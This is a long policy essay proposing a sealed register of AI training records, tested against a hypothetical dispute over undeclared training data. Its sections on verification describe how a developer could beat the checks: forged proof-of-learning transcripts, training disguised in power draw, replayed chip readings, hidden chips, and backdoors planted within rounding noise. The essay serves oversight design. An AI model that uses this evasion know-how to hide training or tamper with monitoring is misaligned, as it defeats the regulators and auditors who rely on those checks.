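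Dahm and colleagues support this objection with a mathematical model. In it, a company can pay for a test that may show whether its product is harmful, and it risks a fine if it conceals the result. Stricter enforcement makes the company more honest about results but less willing to test. The fine makes a bad result more expensive, and the public becomes more trusting of a company that reports nothing, so the company has less reason to test. In one of their examples, letting some companies hide some results is better than enforcing the rule so strictly that they stop testing. The model shows that this effect is possible, but not how large it would be at an AI company.

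The objection is weak for automatically generated records. Larkfield needs checkpoints to recover from chip failures, and it needs data lists and scheduler logs to run the job, so it could hardly stop creating them to avoid a deposit. For test results, the rules could name the tests that a developer must run, so that skipping one would leave a gap in the records.

The objection is strongest for warnings, doubts and informal advice, which nobody has to write down. A register that collected all of these would probably discourage the frank messages that investigators most want to read. A better design would require a short signed approval for each dataset, naming the person responsible, and exclude ordinary conversation. In a dispute, the regulator could still ask a court for the messages.

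## Could the registrar check that deposited records are true?

If the former employee is right, a Larkfield engineer left the gene-sequence folder off the March data list before depositing the list. A registrar who only dates and stores records would not notice the omission.

A notary's word is strongest on events the notary witnessed, such as a signature or a payment. Nobody can watch a training run in that way, but a registrar could repeat part of the calculation to check whether the result matches what Larkfield declared, read the chips' memory during the run, or meter the power cable. If the checkpoints still exist, the registrar can repeat the calculation after a dispute arises. The memory readings and the meter help only if someone arranged them before training began.

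### Repeating part of the calculation

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a method that lets developers show they trained a model when somebody else claims to have done so. Only the real trainer should have the intermediate checkpoints and the data and settings that lead from each one to the next.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* explains the check. The checker picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier one, trains it on the declared data for the declared number of updates, and compares the result with the later one. The two won't match exactly, because chips round their results and the rounding errors vary from run to run. The checker therefore accepts the stretch if

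‖W′ − W‖ < ε,

where W is the later checkpoint that the developer declared, W′ is the checker's own result and ε is the permitted distance. To find the distance, the checker subtracts each parameter in W from its counterpart in W′, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The value of ε has to allow for the hardware's noise and for the number of updates in the stretch.

A later version of the test divides this distance by how far the parameters moved during the stretch. If they moved 10 units in both Larkfield's run and the registrar's, and the two results lie 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. If Larkfield's run included gene sequences that the registrar's run lacked, the results might lie 3 units apart, an error of 30%. These distances are invented, but a real registrar would also have to set a limit on the error. Honest developers could fail under a strict limit,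 and a looser one would make it easier to cheat.

Repeating even part of a training run takes a lot of computation. If the registrar divides Larkfield's run into 1,000 stretches, each takes 8 × 10²² operations. A thousand modern chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need about 56 hours to repeat one stretch. The registrar would also need access to the data, code and checkpoints during that time, presumably inside a trusted cluster.

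In 2022 other researchers showed that a forger could pass the original test without having done the declared training, for example by picking a convenient starting point or making up data that push the parameters in the right direction.

### Testing what the model remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud address these forgeries in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They pose a harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data, in which the developer must show which data produced the model. The developer might cheat, knows the true training history, and may spend more on a forgery than on the training itself.

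One safeguard against made-up data is to take the choice of starting point and data order away from the developer. A public formula computes both from the digests of all the training documents and a short random number. Changing even one letter in one document reorders the whole dataset. A forger therefore can't adjust the data to reach a chosen result, because each adjustment also changes how the training runs.

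Another test uses the model's memory. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this advantage as

average error on unseen text − error on the document.

The advantage jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on a document, then fades. The checker takes a 1% sample of the documents declared for each stretch of training and looks for the jump. If it is missing, either the declared list or the checkpoint is false. This also exposes a developer who joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, since the later checkpoints show no memorization of the earlier data.

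Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter model they trained themselves and on published models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in the larger models but weaker near the end of training, which is when Larkfield's program was allegedly trained on the gene sequences.

They estimate that the new tests would use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any stretches of training the checker repeats. For Larkfield, that would be about 10²⁴ operations, more than three times what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020.

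The tests are much better at catching false claims about declared data than at finding data the developer never mentioned, because the checker can't test the model's memory of a document without having the document. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of the data in a single stretch of training. The memory test did not detect the addition, but the parameters had moved suspiciously far between checkpoints, and repeating the stretch confirmed the discrepancy. They concede that a modest addition in a few stretches would go unnoticed, and that the method can't yet detect copyright violations.

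The regulator in the Larkfield dispute has an advantage over their checker, because the former employee has said what to look for. It could test the checkpoints from before and after the suspect weeks on published gene sequences. A sudden improvement would be strong evidence against the data list. If there were no improvement, the folder might still have contained sequences other than those tested.

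Choi and colleagues call their methods an opening proposal and don't prove mathematically that a forger can't beat them. But a deposit gives the checker time. As *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* points out, a developer has to commit to its account without knowing how others will test it. If Larkfield deposits a false list in March, the list has to survive any test that someone invents in the next two years.

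### How many checks are enough

The registrar can't check every item, so it has to pick items at random. Suppose 1% of the items in a register are false and the registrar checks 300 of them. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a true item, so the chance that all 300 do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The registrar therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false item.

| Share of items that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
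|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false items and hardly at all on the size of the register, so dividing the training into smaller items reduces the work of checking. Repeating 300 of 1,000 stretches would mean redoing 30% of the original training, while repeating 300 of 100,000 shorter stretches would mean redoing only 0.3%. But Larkfield would then have to keep a checkpoint at every boundary until the draw, and 100,000 checkpoints would fill 1,400 petabytes.

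Liu and Sharma avoid the storage by having their program repeat its random 1% of updates while the parameters are still in memory. The program caught nearly all replaced, added or missing data at the amounts that other researchers consider enough to corrupt a model. Its record also lets a checker test whether a particular text was in the training data, which is the regulator's question about the gene sequences.

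The calculation assumes that the registrar draws the sample, that checking a false item always exposes it, and that the list includes every item. The last assumption is the hardest to ensure.

### Snapshots from inside the chips

In 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that the chips themselves keep evidence. At random moments, built-in software would pause a chip and copy the portion of the model's parameters in its memory. The developer would store the copy, and the chip would either store the copy's digest or sign the digest and send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in innocent parameters just before each copy was made.

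An inspector would later choose chips from a directory of owners, compare the chips' serial numbers, look for physical tampering and read out the digests of model parameters. For each digest, the developer would have to produce a training transcript that leads to those parameters. The inspector would test the transcript with methods like those of Choi and colleagues.

The number of inspections follows from the same reasoning as the 300 checks. Suppose the forbidden part of a run takes 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 4,000 chips working at full speed for a year, and the company owns 100,000 chips, so about 4% of them are involved. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding some.

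Only a snapshot from the part of the run beyond the legal threshold can show a violation, because an earlier one is also consistent with a run that stopped in time. Larkfield's alleged excess is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Catching that with the same confidence would take about 770 inspections a year.

Inspecting registered chips can't reveal a training run done on chips the registrar doesn't know about. If Larkfield had 4,000 chips outside the directory, it could do the whole forbidden run on them, and inspectors could check all 100,000 registered chips without finding a trace of it. The 2023 proposal would have an international body track every chip from the factory to its owner. It notes that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that because of these unmonitored chips, inspectors could detect only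 runs above a certain size. Several owners could also each lend a small share of their chips to one run, so inspectors would have to sample chips across all owners together.

### Bills and power meters

The cloud provider's bill puts an upper limit on how much computation Larkfield could have done. A chip of the kind in the 2023 proposal can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the usual 16-bit format. If the bill showed fewer than 28 million chip-hours, Larkfield could not have reached 10²⁶ operations on those chips in that format. If it showed 60 million, the limit would be about 2.2 × 10²⁶. The chips would have run at 37% of their maximum speed by Larkfield's figure and 51% by the regulator's. Both are possible, so the bill wouldn't show which figure is right.

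A power meter outside Larkfield's control seems more promising, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden calculation a meter would miss. In their model,

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The meter measures only total power. The operator can change the energy per operation by changing the number format, the values being multiplied or the voltage, and can also adjust the fans and idle states. A few energy-intensive operations can therefore draw the same power as many low-energy ones.

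These ranges come from measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to evade the meter hid at least 41% of capacity. If the same share could be hidden on a cluster able to do 2 × 10²⁶ operations during Larkfield's run, the hidden work could be as large as the whole declared run.

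The limit fell to 0.059 when the verifier could also repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions and rely on further restrictions. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work took place, which a meter can't confirm. Repeating stretches of training would confirm it, so the two methods are more useful together than alone.

Meters are better at recognising training than at measuring it, and a registrar needs to recognise training to test a return in which an operator reports that a cluster was idle or only answering customers' questions. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one chip. Their program used five seconds of current readings to distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and other computing with 97% accuracy, mostly because each parameter update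 leaves a recognisable pattern. They prefer an outside probe to the chip's own readings because the operator's software reports those and could replay old ones.

A program trained on other disguises still detected three of the four kinds of disguised training at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which slips small updates into ordinary use, between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule for the dip in current that an update causes raised that rate. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

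Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in the power draw of a whole site, which would be easier than clamping a probe to every chip. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% rate of false alarms. The best disguise they found, varying the work in each cycle, escaped detection 13% of the time over a whole day, and in small trials a model trained this way needed about two to nearly four times the compute to learn as much. However, all the power data was simulated, and other work with a regular rhythm could also set off the alarm.

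*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach on a single chip. A monitor first records the permitted work, then flags anything that looks different. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

When training made up about 5% of the recording used to set the monitor's alarm level, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no alarm on honest work. Larkfield could deliberately include training in the recording if it supplied the recording itself. To prevent this, the registrar would have to be present during the recording and check what the chips were running, much as a notary checks identity papers before a signing.

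These meters could reveal an unannounced run or a false report that hardware was idle, but none of them can show which data a run used, such as whether it included gene sequences.

### Network taps and signed reports

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two technical sources that would provide more evidence. A device on the cables between chips would copy the traffic so that a secure computer could compare it with the declared job. The chip itself would also use built-in security features to record what program it ran and sign the report.

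Some chips already have versions of these features. But Baker and colleagues find that chip reports still face unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and that owners may have to replace insecure chips. The most reliable network devices would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. They conclude that, until there is substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the chip methods, network methods and meters. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are ready now, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

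### Training that cannot repeat itself

Reinforcement learning makes most of these checks harder. The model writes answers, a scoring program grades them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply here because nobody has the data in advance, so no formula can fix its order.

If Larkfield deposited the answers and grades each day, a registrar could still repeat the updates that followed from them and rerun the scoring program. It would be harder to confirm that the model wrote those answers. Regenerating them might not produce the same text, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then the rest of the answer. The registrar could instead load the checkpoint and calculate how likely the model was to give each deposited answer. This would expose answers that the model would almost never write, but not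 a developer who generated many answers and deposited only the convenient ones.

The registrar also can't reliably tell from the finished model which questions the developer used. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tries to infer them by comparing a released model with an earlier checkpoint. Questions that the model could already answer well are hard to detect, because it had little left to learn from them.

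Even in ordinary training, a check has to allow for rounding errors, and a cheat could hide small changes within that allowance. Choi and colleagues' method can't detect very small changes to the parameters, which might be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal triggers. Liu and Sharma reduce the noise from rounding by saving the exact compiled program for each update, so that they can replay the update faithfully.

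Repeated work inside a run also complicates the count of operations, because chips often recalculate intermediate results to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that nominally takes 10²⁵ operations but actually uses 1.5 × 10²⁵. At the same ratio, Larkfield's 8 × 10²⁵ would become 1.2 × 10²⁶. Unless the rule specifies which operations count, an honest declaration and an accurate measurement could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

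### What is ready in 2026

In a survey published in November 2024 and again in June 2025, Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| A registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power and network readings with recordings of approved work | High | Under 2 years |
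| Adding up verified chip use to show that too little is left for a forbidden run | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Repeating parts of a run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A secure monitoring processor beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

A registry is among the easiest items on the list, but most methods for checking whether its contents are true take longer. The estimates also assume strong political support. Two years later, Kimpson found no earlier experiment that compared readings from outside the chip with recordings of approved work.

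No one appears to have published a trial of repeating parts of a training run at frontier scale. The largest test is probably Liu and Sharma's, on a model with 2 billion parameters. Their model was about 16 times the size of the one Choi and colleagues trained in 2023, but a trillion-parameter model would be 500 times the size of theirs. Their method also relies on a sealed checking program on the developer's own machines, which they assume the developer can't alter or imitate. A registrar who accepted the program's output would be trusting the people who designed it.

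Cryptography could eventually remove much of this need for trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that each update followed correctly from the data and parameters the developer had committed to, without revealing either. If Larkfield could prove this for every update, it couldn't have trained on even one undeclared document. The proofs can be combined into one certificate for the whole run.

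Proofs of training still take a great deal of computation. Researchers have started with fine-tuning, where only a small added part of the model changes, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the work so far as early formal definitions and prototypes. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model, proving one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about a day, and a training run has many thousands of updates.

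### How much the registrar would have to see

All of these checks need some access to the model or the machines, and Larkfield would prefer to give as little as possible. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each kind of access helps an auditor.

One experiment is close to the problem of false records. A developer receives a question about one case but secretly reports the model's answer to a different one. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, however many questions it asked or how large a program it used. The score rose to roughly 0.69 on average when the auditor could also see the model's raw scores and internal calculations. The models were very small, with five inputs each, so the results may not carry over to a language model.

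Goyal and colleagues did use large language models in another test, in which the auditor had to tell lies from honest replies. With 100 examples and access to one internal layer, the auditor scored 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 examples and no internal access. But on kinds of lies that weren't in its examples, its score fell to an average of 0.67, even with full access. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, asking the model more questions helped more than access to its internals.

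A registrar that receives only a table of safety-test answers is in the same position as the auditor who could do no better than chance. It could do much better by loading the deposited checkpoint, confirming the digest and running the test to see the score for itself. This takes far less computing than training, but Larkfield would first have to agree to let someone outside the company load its model.

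## Who should keep the register, and who may open it?

The registrar would hold encrypted records from competing companies, and might have to open a company's record for a regulator that wants to fine it. The registrar would therefore need a company such as Larkfield to trust it with secrets and the regulator to trust it not to favour that company.

### Five candidates

Numbering deposits and issuing receipts is simple, but keeping thieves out, resisting pressure from a rich client and opening a file when the client objects are harder. The ratings below are judgments about how well each candidate would handle these harder tasks.

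| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Security | Legal reach | Acceptability to foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Good towards developers, poor towards its own government | Depends on its budget | Potentially high, but spies would target it | Strong at home | Low |
| Existing notaries | Good | High for records, low for AI | Good for deeds, untested for AI secrets | Strong in civil-law countries, very weak in most of the US | Fair |
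| Licensed private firms | Poor if the developer chooses and pays them | Potentially high | Varies | Whatever the licence and contract provide | Fair |
| Cloud providers | Poor | High | High | Mostly contractual | Low |
| International body | Good towards any one country | It would have to recruit | Depends on its members | None without a treaty | Highest |

The best-known plan for a government keeper is *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It suggests a secure office inside the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The models and the data would stay with the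 developers. A company that filed a deceptive description could at least lose its registration, and nobody could legally deploy or use an unregistered model.

The ban on use is a strength because Larkfield's customers would ask for proof of registration. But the registry would hold only Larkfield's description of its data. In the dispute over the gene sequences, the registry could prove what Larkfield had told the government, but it could prove nothing about the folder. If developers also filed digests of their data lists, a court could later check the originals against them.

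An agency also shouldn't keep records for a dispute in which it is a party. If the regulator stored Larkfield's sealed files, Larkfield would suspect it of reading them, even if it never did. A court registry or a national archive would be better. Foreign governments would still object. France, for example, is unlikely to want its developers' records held in an American department.

Notaries already have much of what a custodian of training records would need. Germany's notarial archive stores encrypted files that its operator can't read, and a French notary's certificate would have special legal force for whatever the notary observed. But most leading developers are American, and most of the United States has no comparable office. The EU could require deposits from any company that sells there, perhaps through the representative that foreign developers must already appoint under the AI Act.

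Private firms could hire engineers more easily, but they can go bankrupt, and their certificates would start with a lower legal status. Cloud providers have the skill and secure buildings but too many ties to developers. Google rents out chips and trains its own frontier models, and Microsoft is OpenAI's partner and its co-defendant in the newspaper lawsuit. A provider would be more useful as a second source, sending copies of developers' bills directly to the registrar.

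An international body would be the easiest for rival countries to accept. Brundage and colleagues expect that checking an agreement between the United States and China could require auditors from several countries, some with security clearances. They also describe legal obstacles to this, as China requires companies to store "important data" locally and to get approval before sending it abroad, and US rules can block access to AI data by countries the US government considers a concern. The nearest existing body is a network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024 with ten members, which has run joint tests but does not include China.

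Digests may offer a way around this. Each country's keeper could hold the sealed files and send the international body only the 32-byte root of each day's deposits. A government could then not rewrite its own companies' records undetected, and trade secrets would stay in the country. Lawyers would have to confirm that the data laws allow even this.

For a first register, a public office separate from the regulator could therefore keep the index and the sealed files, and licensed firms could do the technical checks. Where the notaries have their own archive, it could keep the index and files instead.

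### How notaries can refuse a paying client

Vidal paid the notary who recorded his purchase of Morel's farmhouse, but he couldn't have paid the notary to favour him in the deed. The state appoints French and German notaries and sets the fees for most deeds. German law generally voids private fee agreements, so a client can't reward a helpful notary with a higher fee. A notary must also decline cases that involve their own interests or close relatives. Notaries are personally liable and regularly inspected, so one who cheats for a single client could lose the whole practice.

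These rules work partly because each client provides so little of a notary's income. French notaries handled about 320 deeds each in 2022, so most could afford to lose a client who wanted a false entry. If a registrar served a dozen developers that paid equal fees, losing one would cut its income by about 8%. State appointment and fixed fees would therefore not be enough to keep registrars independent if developers could choose between them.

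### What changed the auditors' reports in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such choices can matter. Factories there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit, and each used to choose and pay its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could remove auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

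*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The experimenters, at random |
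| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees from a common pool |
| Repeat measurements by someone else | None that affected the auditor | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors in the old system were probably not taking all the measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the limit.

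Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some worked in both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported more accurately on plants in the new one. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 28%, and the state adopted the reforms in January 2015. The new system didn't remove all the bias, since suspiciously many readings were still just below the limit.

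The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Auditors who measure smoke also do a different job from a registrar who receives files. But the conflict of interest is the same, and a register could adopt all four changes. Developers would pay into a common pool, a public office would assign the registrar and the technical inspectors, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the checks without warning.

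Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy because so few people are qualified. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety testing of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known groups, has between 21 and 50 staff. If only three or four firms qualified, a developer would soon know them all, although the common pool and the repeat checks would still help.

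### The auditors that AI companies are about to hire

American AI companies are about to get outside auditors on terms closer to Gujarat's old system. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

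In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also leaves open who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it doesn't define qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest, so a company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the argument is sound. These accounts of the accord describe no requirement for a company to deposit its training records with anyone, so an auditor who arrives in January may find only the records the company has kept.

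How much such an audit proves depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Usual length | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, since the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
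| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A three-week test at level 1 might well satisfy the accord but would not uncover Larkfield's missing folder. At level 2, the auditor would see samples of the training logs and some of the training data. If Larkfield had deposited digests of those records, the auditor could at least check that nobody had rewritten them for the audit.

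From level 3 upwards, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay the auditor. They mention insurers, a regulator-run pool and an industry levy, but don't recommend any one of these because there is so little evidence on how well they work. Some of that evidence comes from Gujarat.

### Notaries who wrote what their clients wanted

Spain's colonial notaries also had official appointments and a fee schedule. But in *Copies and Originals*, Premo (2020) credits the historian Kathryn Burns with showing how often official writers in Cuzco, Peru, distorted or forged contracts and court papers, or left parts of them blank.

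Burns (2005), in *Dentro de la ciudad letrada*, discusses a notarial deed that Clara de Montoya, a devout laywoman, signed in 1701. It gave her home to her parish priest and his successors, and stated that this was her own wish. Three years later, she used a different notary to make a will disowning the gift. She declared that the priest, who was also her confessor, had summoned her to his house, that she hadn't understood the deed, and that she had been too ashamed to object in front of so many people. Burns accepts that she might have changed her mind. The first notary may have been the priest's accomplice, a neutral clerk, or someone who feared him.

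The register preserved the exact words of the deed but not the pressure behind them. A Larkfield engineer whose manager insists on a false daily return would be in a similar position, and would need a second office to record the objection, like the one Montoya found.

The notaries had reasons to please powerful clients. An office in Cuzco cost 9,000 pesos in the early seventeenth century, a large sum that the buyer had to earn back. Convents were among their best customers. The nuns of Santa Clara trusted the notary Pedro de Cáceres so completely that in 1696 and 1697 they signed blank pages in his register and left him to add the text of their loans. He never did, and about thirty years later another notary filled in the missing contracts and wrote, as the standard form required, that he had seen the money change hands.

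A sealed deposit could be as empty as those pages, so each year the registrar should open a few randomly chosen sealed files with the developer present to check whether the contents match the labels.

### The DigiNotar break-in

An honest keeper can also fail. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, began in 1998 as a "privately-owned notarial collaboration", according to Fox-IT, the security firm that later investigated it. It issued website certificates, including those of Dutch government services.

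In June 2011 an intruder got into DigiNotar's systems. According to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*, the intruder created the first false certificate on 10 July and at least 531 in all. Somebody used one of them to impersonate Google and intercept the traffic of users in Iran, affecting 298,140 internet addresses.

Accounts differ on when DigiNotar noticed the break-in. SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet attacks, says it was 19 June, but IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that the attack went undetected for more than a month. The company revoked some of the certificates and told nobody. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) recounts that the government learned of the break-in on 29 August, after an Iranian user had posted a warning online. The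 government then withdrew its trust in all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

The investigators couldn't fully reconstruct what had happened. DigiNotar had no outside keeper for its records, and it generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* quotes the investigators' finding that someone had tampered with the logs.

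An intruder at a training register could sign false receipts, though these would conflict with the linked receipts and daily roots that other people held. The registrar should send its logs to a separate organisation, and the law should require the registrar to report any break-in within a day or so. A second keeper should have a complete copy of the register, because developers would still need it if the first collapsed.

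Theft is a bigger worry than forged receipts. A thief who broke into a central archive might get every developer's secrets, not only those of a single company such as Larkfield. Leaving most checkpoints with the developers and splitting the keys would limit the damage. The sealed files would be most exposed when somebody opened them, so they should be opened on a computer with no network connection, and the registrar should destroy the readable copy afterwards.

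### Who can see a notary's original

Notaries owe their clients secrecy. In France, a notary may show a deed or give a copy only to the parties, their heirs and their successors, unless a judge orders otherwise. Vidal can therefore get a copy of his deed without a judge's order, but a neighbour who claims the orchard would need one.

This rule doesn't transfer well to training records, because a deposit has only one party. Larkfield could open its own record at any time, but anyone who wanted to use it against Larkfield would need a court order.

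Source-code escrow comes closer. Suppose a hospital depends on billing software from a small company. If the company closed, nobody could repair the program without its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. The company therefore leaves a copy with an escrow agent, under a contract that names the hospital as the beneficiary and lists the events that trigger the code's release, typically bankruptcy or a failure to maintain the software.

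When the hospital believes one of these events has occurred, it notifies the agent, and the agent notifies the company. The company usually has a fixed period to object, often ten business days. If it doesn't object, the agent releases the code, which the hospital may use only to keep its own system running. If it does, the agent generally waits for an arbitrator or court to decide.

A register could adopt the named beneficiary, the written conditions, the notice and the limits on use. But software companies often don't fight a release, because by then they have closed or lost interest. Larkfield would still be in business and would object every time, so its objections shouldn't be able to delay the process for long.

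### Opening a sealed training record

The rules proposed below combine the court order used for notarial registers with the notice period used in escrow. Each request would have to identify a record by its number, or by its kind and date, so that nobody could search the whole archive in the hope of finding something.

| Who asks | What they must show | Notice to the developer | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
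| The developer | Its identity | None needed | A certified copy |
| The regulator, for a routine check | Nothing, if the registrar picks the record at random | Two business days | Confirmation that the file matches its label and digest |
| The regulator, in a dispute | Specific facts suggesting that the record contradicts a declaration | Ten business days, then a judge decides within ten more | An expert's report and the relevant extract |
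| Accident investigators | A serious incident involving the model | Two business days | The relevant records, in confidence |
| A private opponent, such as an author | A lawsuit that a judge has allowed to proceed, and no easier way to get the evidence | Twenty business days, then a judge decides | The answer to a set question, such as whether the data list includes a certain book |
| Anyone above, in an emergency | A judge's finding that delay would endanger people or evidence | Within three days after the opening | Only what the emergency requires |

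A foreign regulator would apply through the courts of the country that holds the file, as it would for most other evidence.

The definition of a serious incident should include an unauthorised break-in by a company's agents, even if nobody was hurt. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face was not a "critical safety incident" under California's law, so if the register borrowed that definition, investigators of a similar attack couldn't use the quicker route.

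In the Larkfield dispute, the regulator would cite the former employee's statement and ask for the data list of 14 March. The registrar would notify Larkfield and give it ten business days to respond. Larkfield might argue that the employee had left before March, or that the list would reveal its suppliers. If the judge approved the request, the key holders would combine their shares, and an expert would search the list for the folder. The regulator would receive the lines that mention the folder, or a statement that there were none. The rest would stay secret. The registrar would record in the index that the list had been opened, who was present and what they saw.

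Advance notice is usually risky in an investigation because it gives a suspect time to destroy evidence. Larkfield couldn't change the sealed list, but it could delete related messages or pressure witnesses. The notice should therefore come with an order to preserve everything connected with the record.

### What developers would say

Larkfield's strongest objection is that its secrets could leak. An expert who has read its data list can't forget it, and might work for a competitor next year. The judge could bar the expert from working for competitors for a while and let Larkfield challenge the choice of expert. Often a program could do the search instead and return only the answer. Larkfield could fairly insist that an expert who needs one file sees only that file. Some risk would remain, which is a reason to keep the number of openings small.

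Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. If the registrar employed 30 people at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, and a dozen developers split the bill equally, each would pay $625,000. The budget is invented, but that share is close to the price of a level 1 audit and far below the cost of training a frontier model. Larkfield would probably spend more on its own engineers' time. Equal shares would be hard on a small developer, so the fee should rise with the compute a company uses.

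Larkfield might also object that it would be building a case against itself. In the United States, companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them under a subpoena even if doing so could incriminate that employee. Prosecutors may not then use the act of handing them over against the employee personally. European competition law protects companies slightly more. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Court of Justice allowed the Commission to demand documents that could prove a violation, but not to force a company to give answers admitting one.

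The deposit rules could respect the same distinction by requiring companies to hand over records but not to admit wrongdoing. Larkfield would have to deposit the list of files its program loaded, but not a statement on whether using them was legal.

Individual employees have a better claim to protection than the company does. An engineer who signs a daily return makes a personal statement, and a true statement might expose the engineer to prosecution. The rules should let that engineer decline to sign without giving a reason, and require Larkfield to find someone else who can check the facts and sign.
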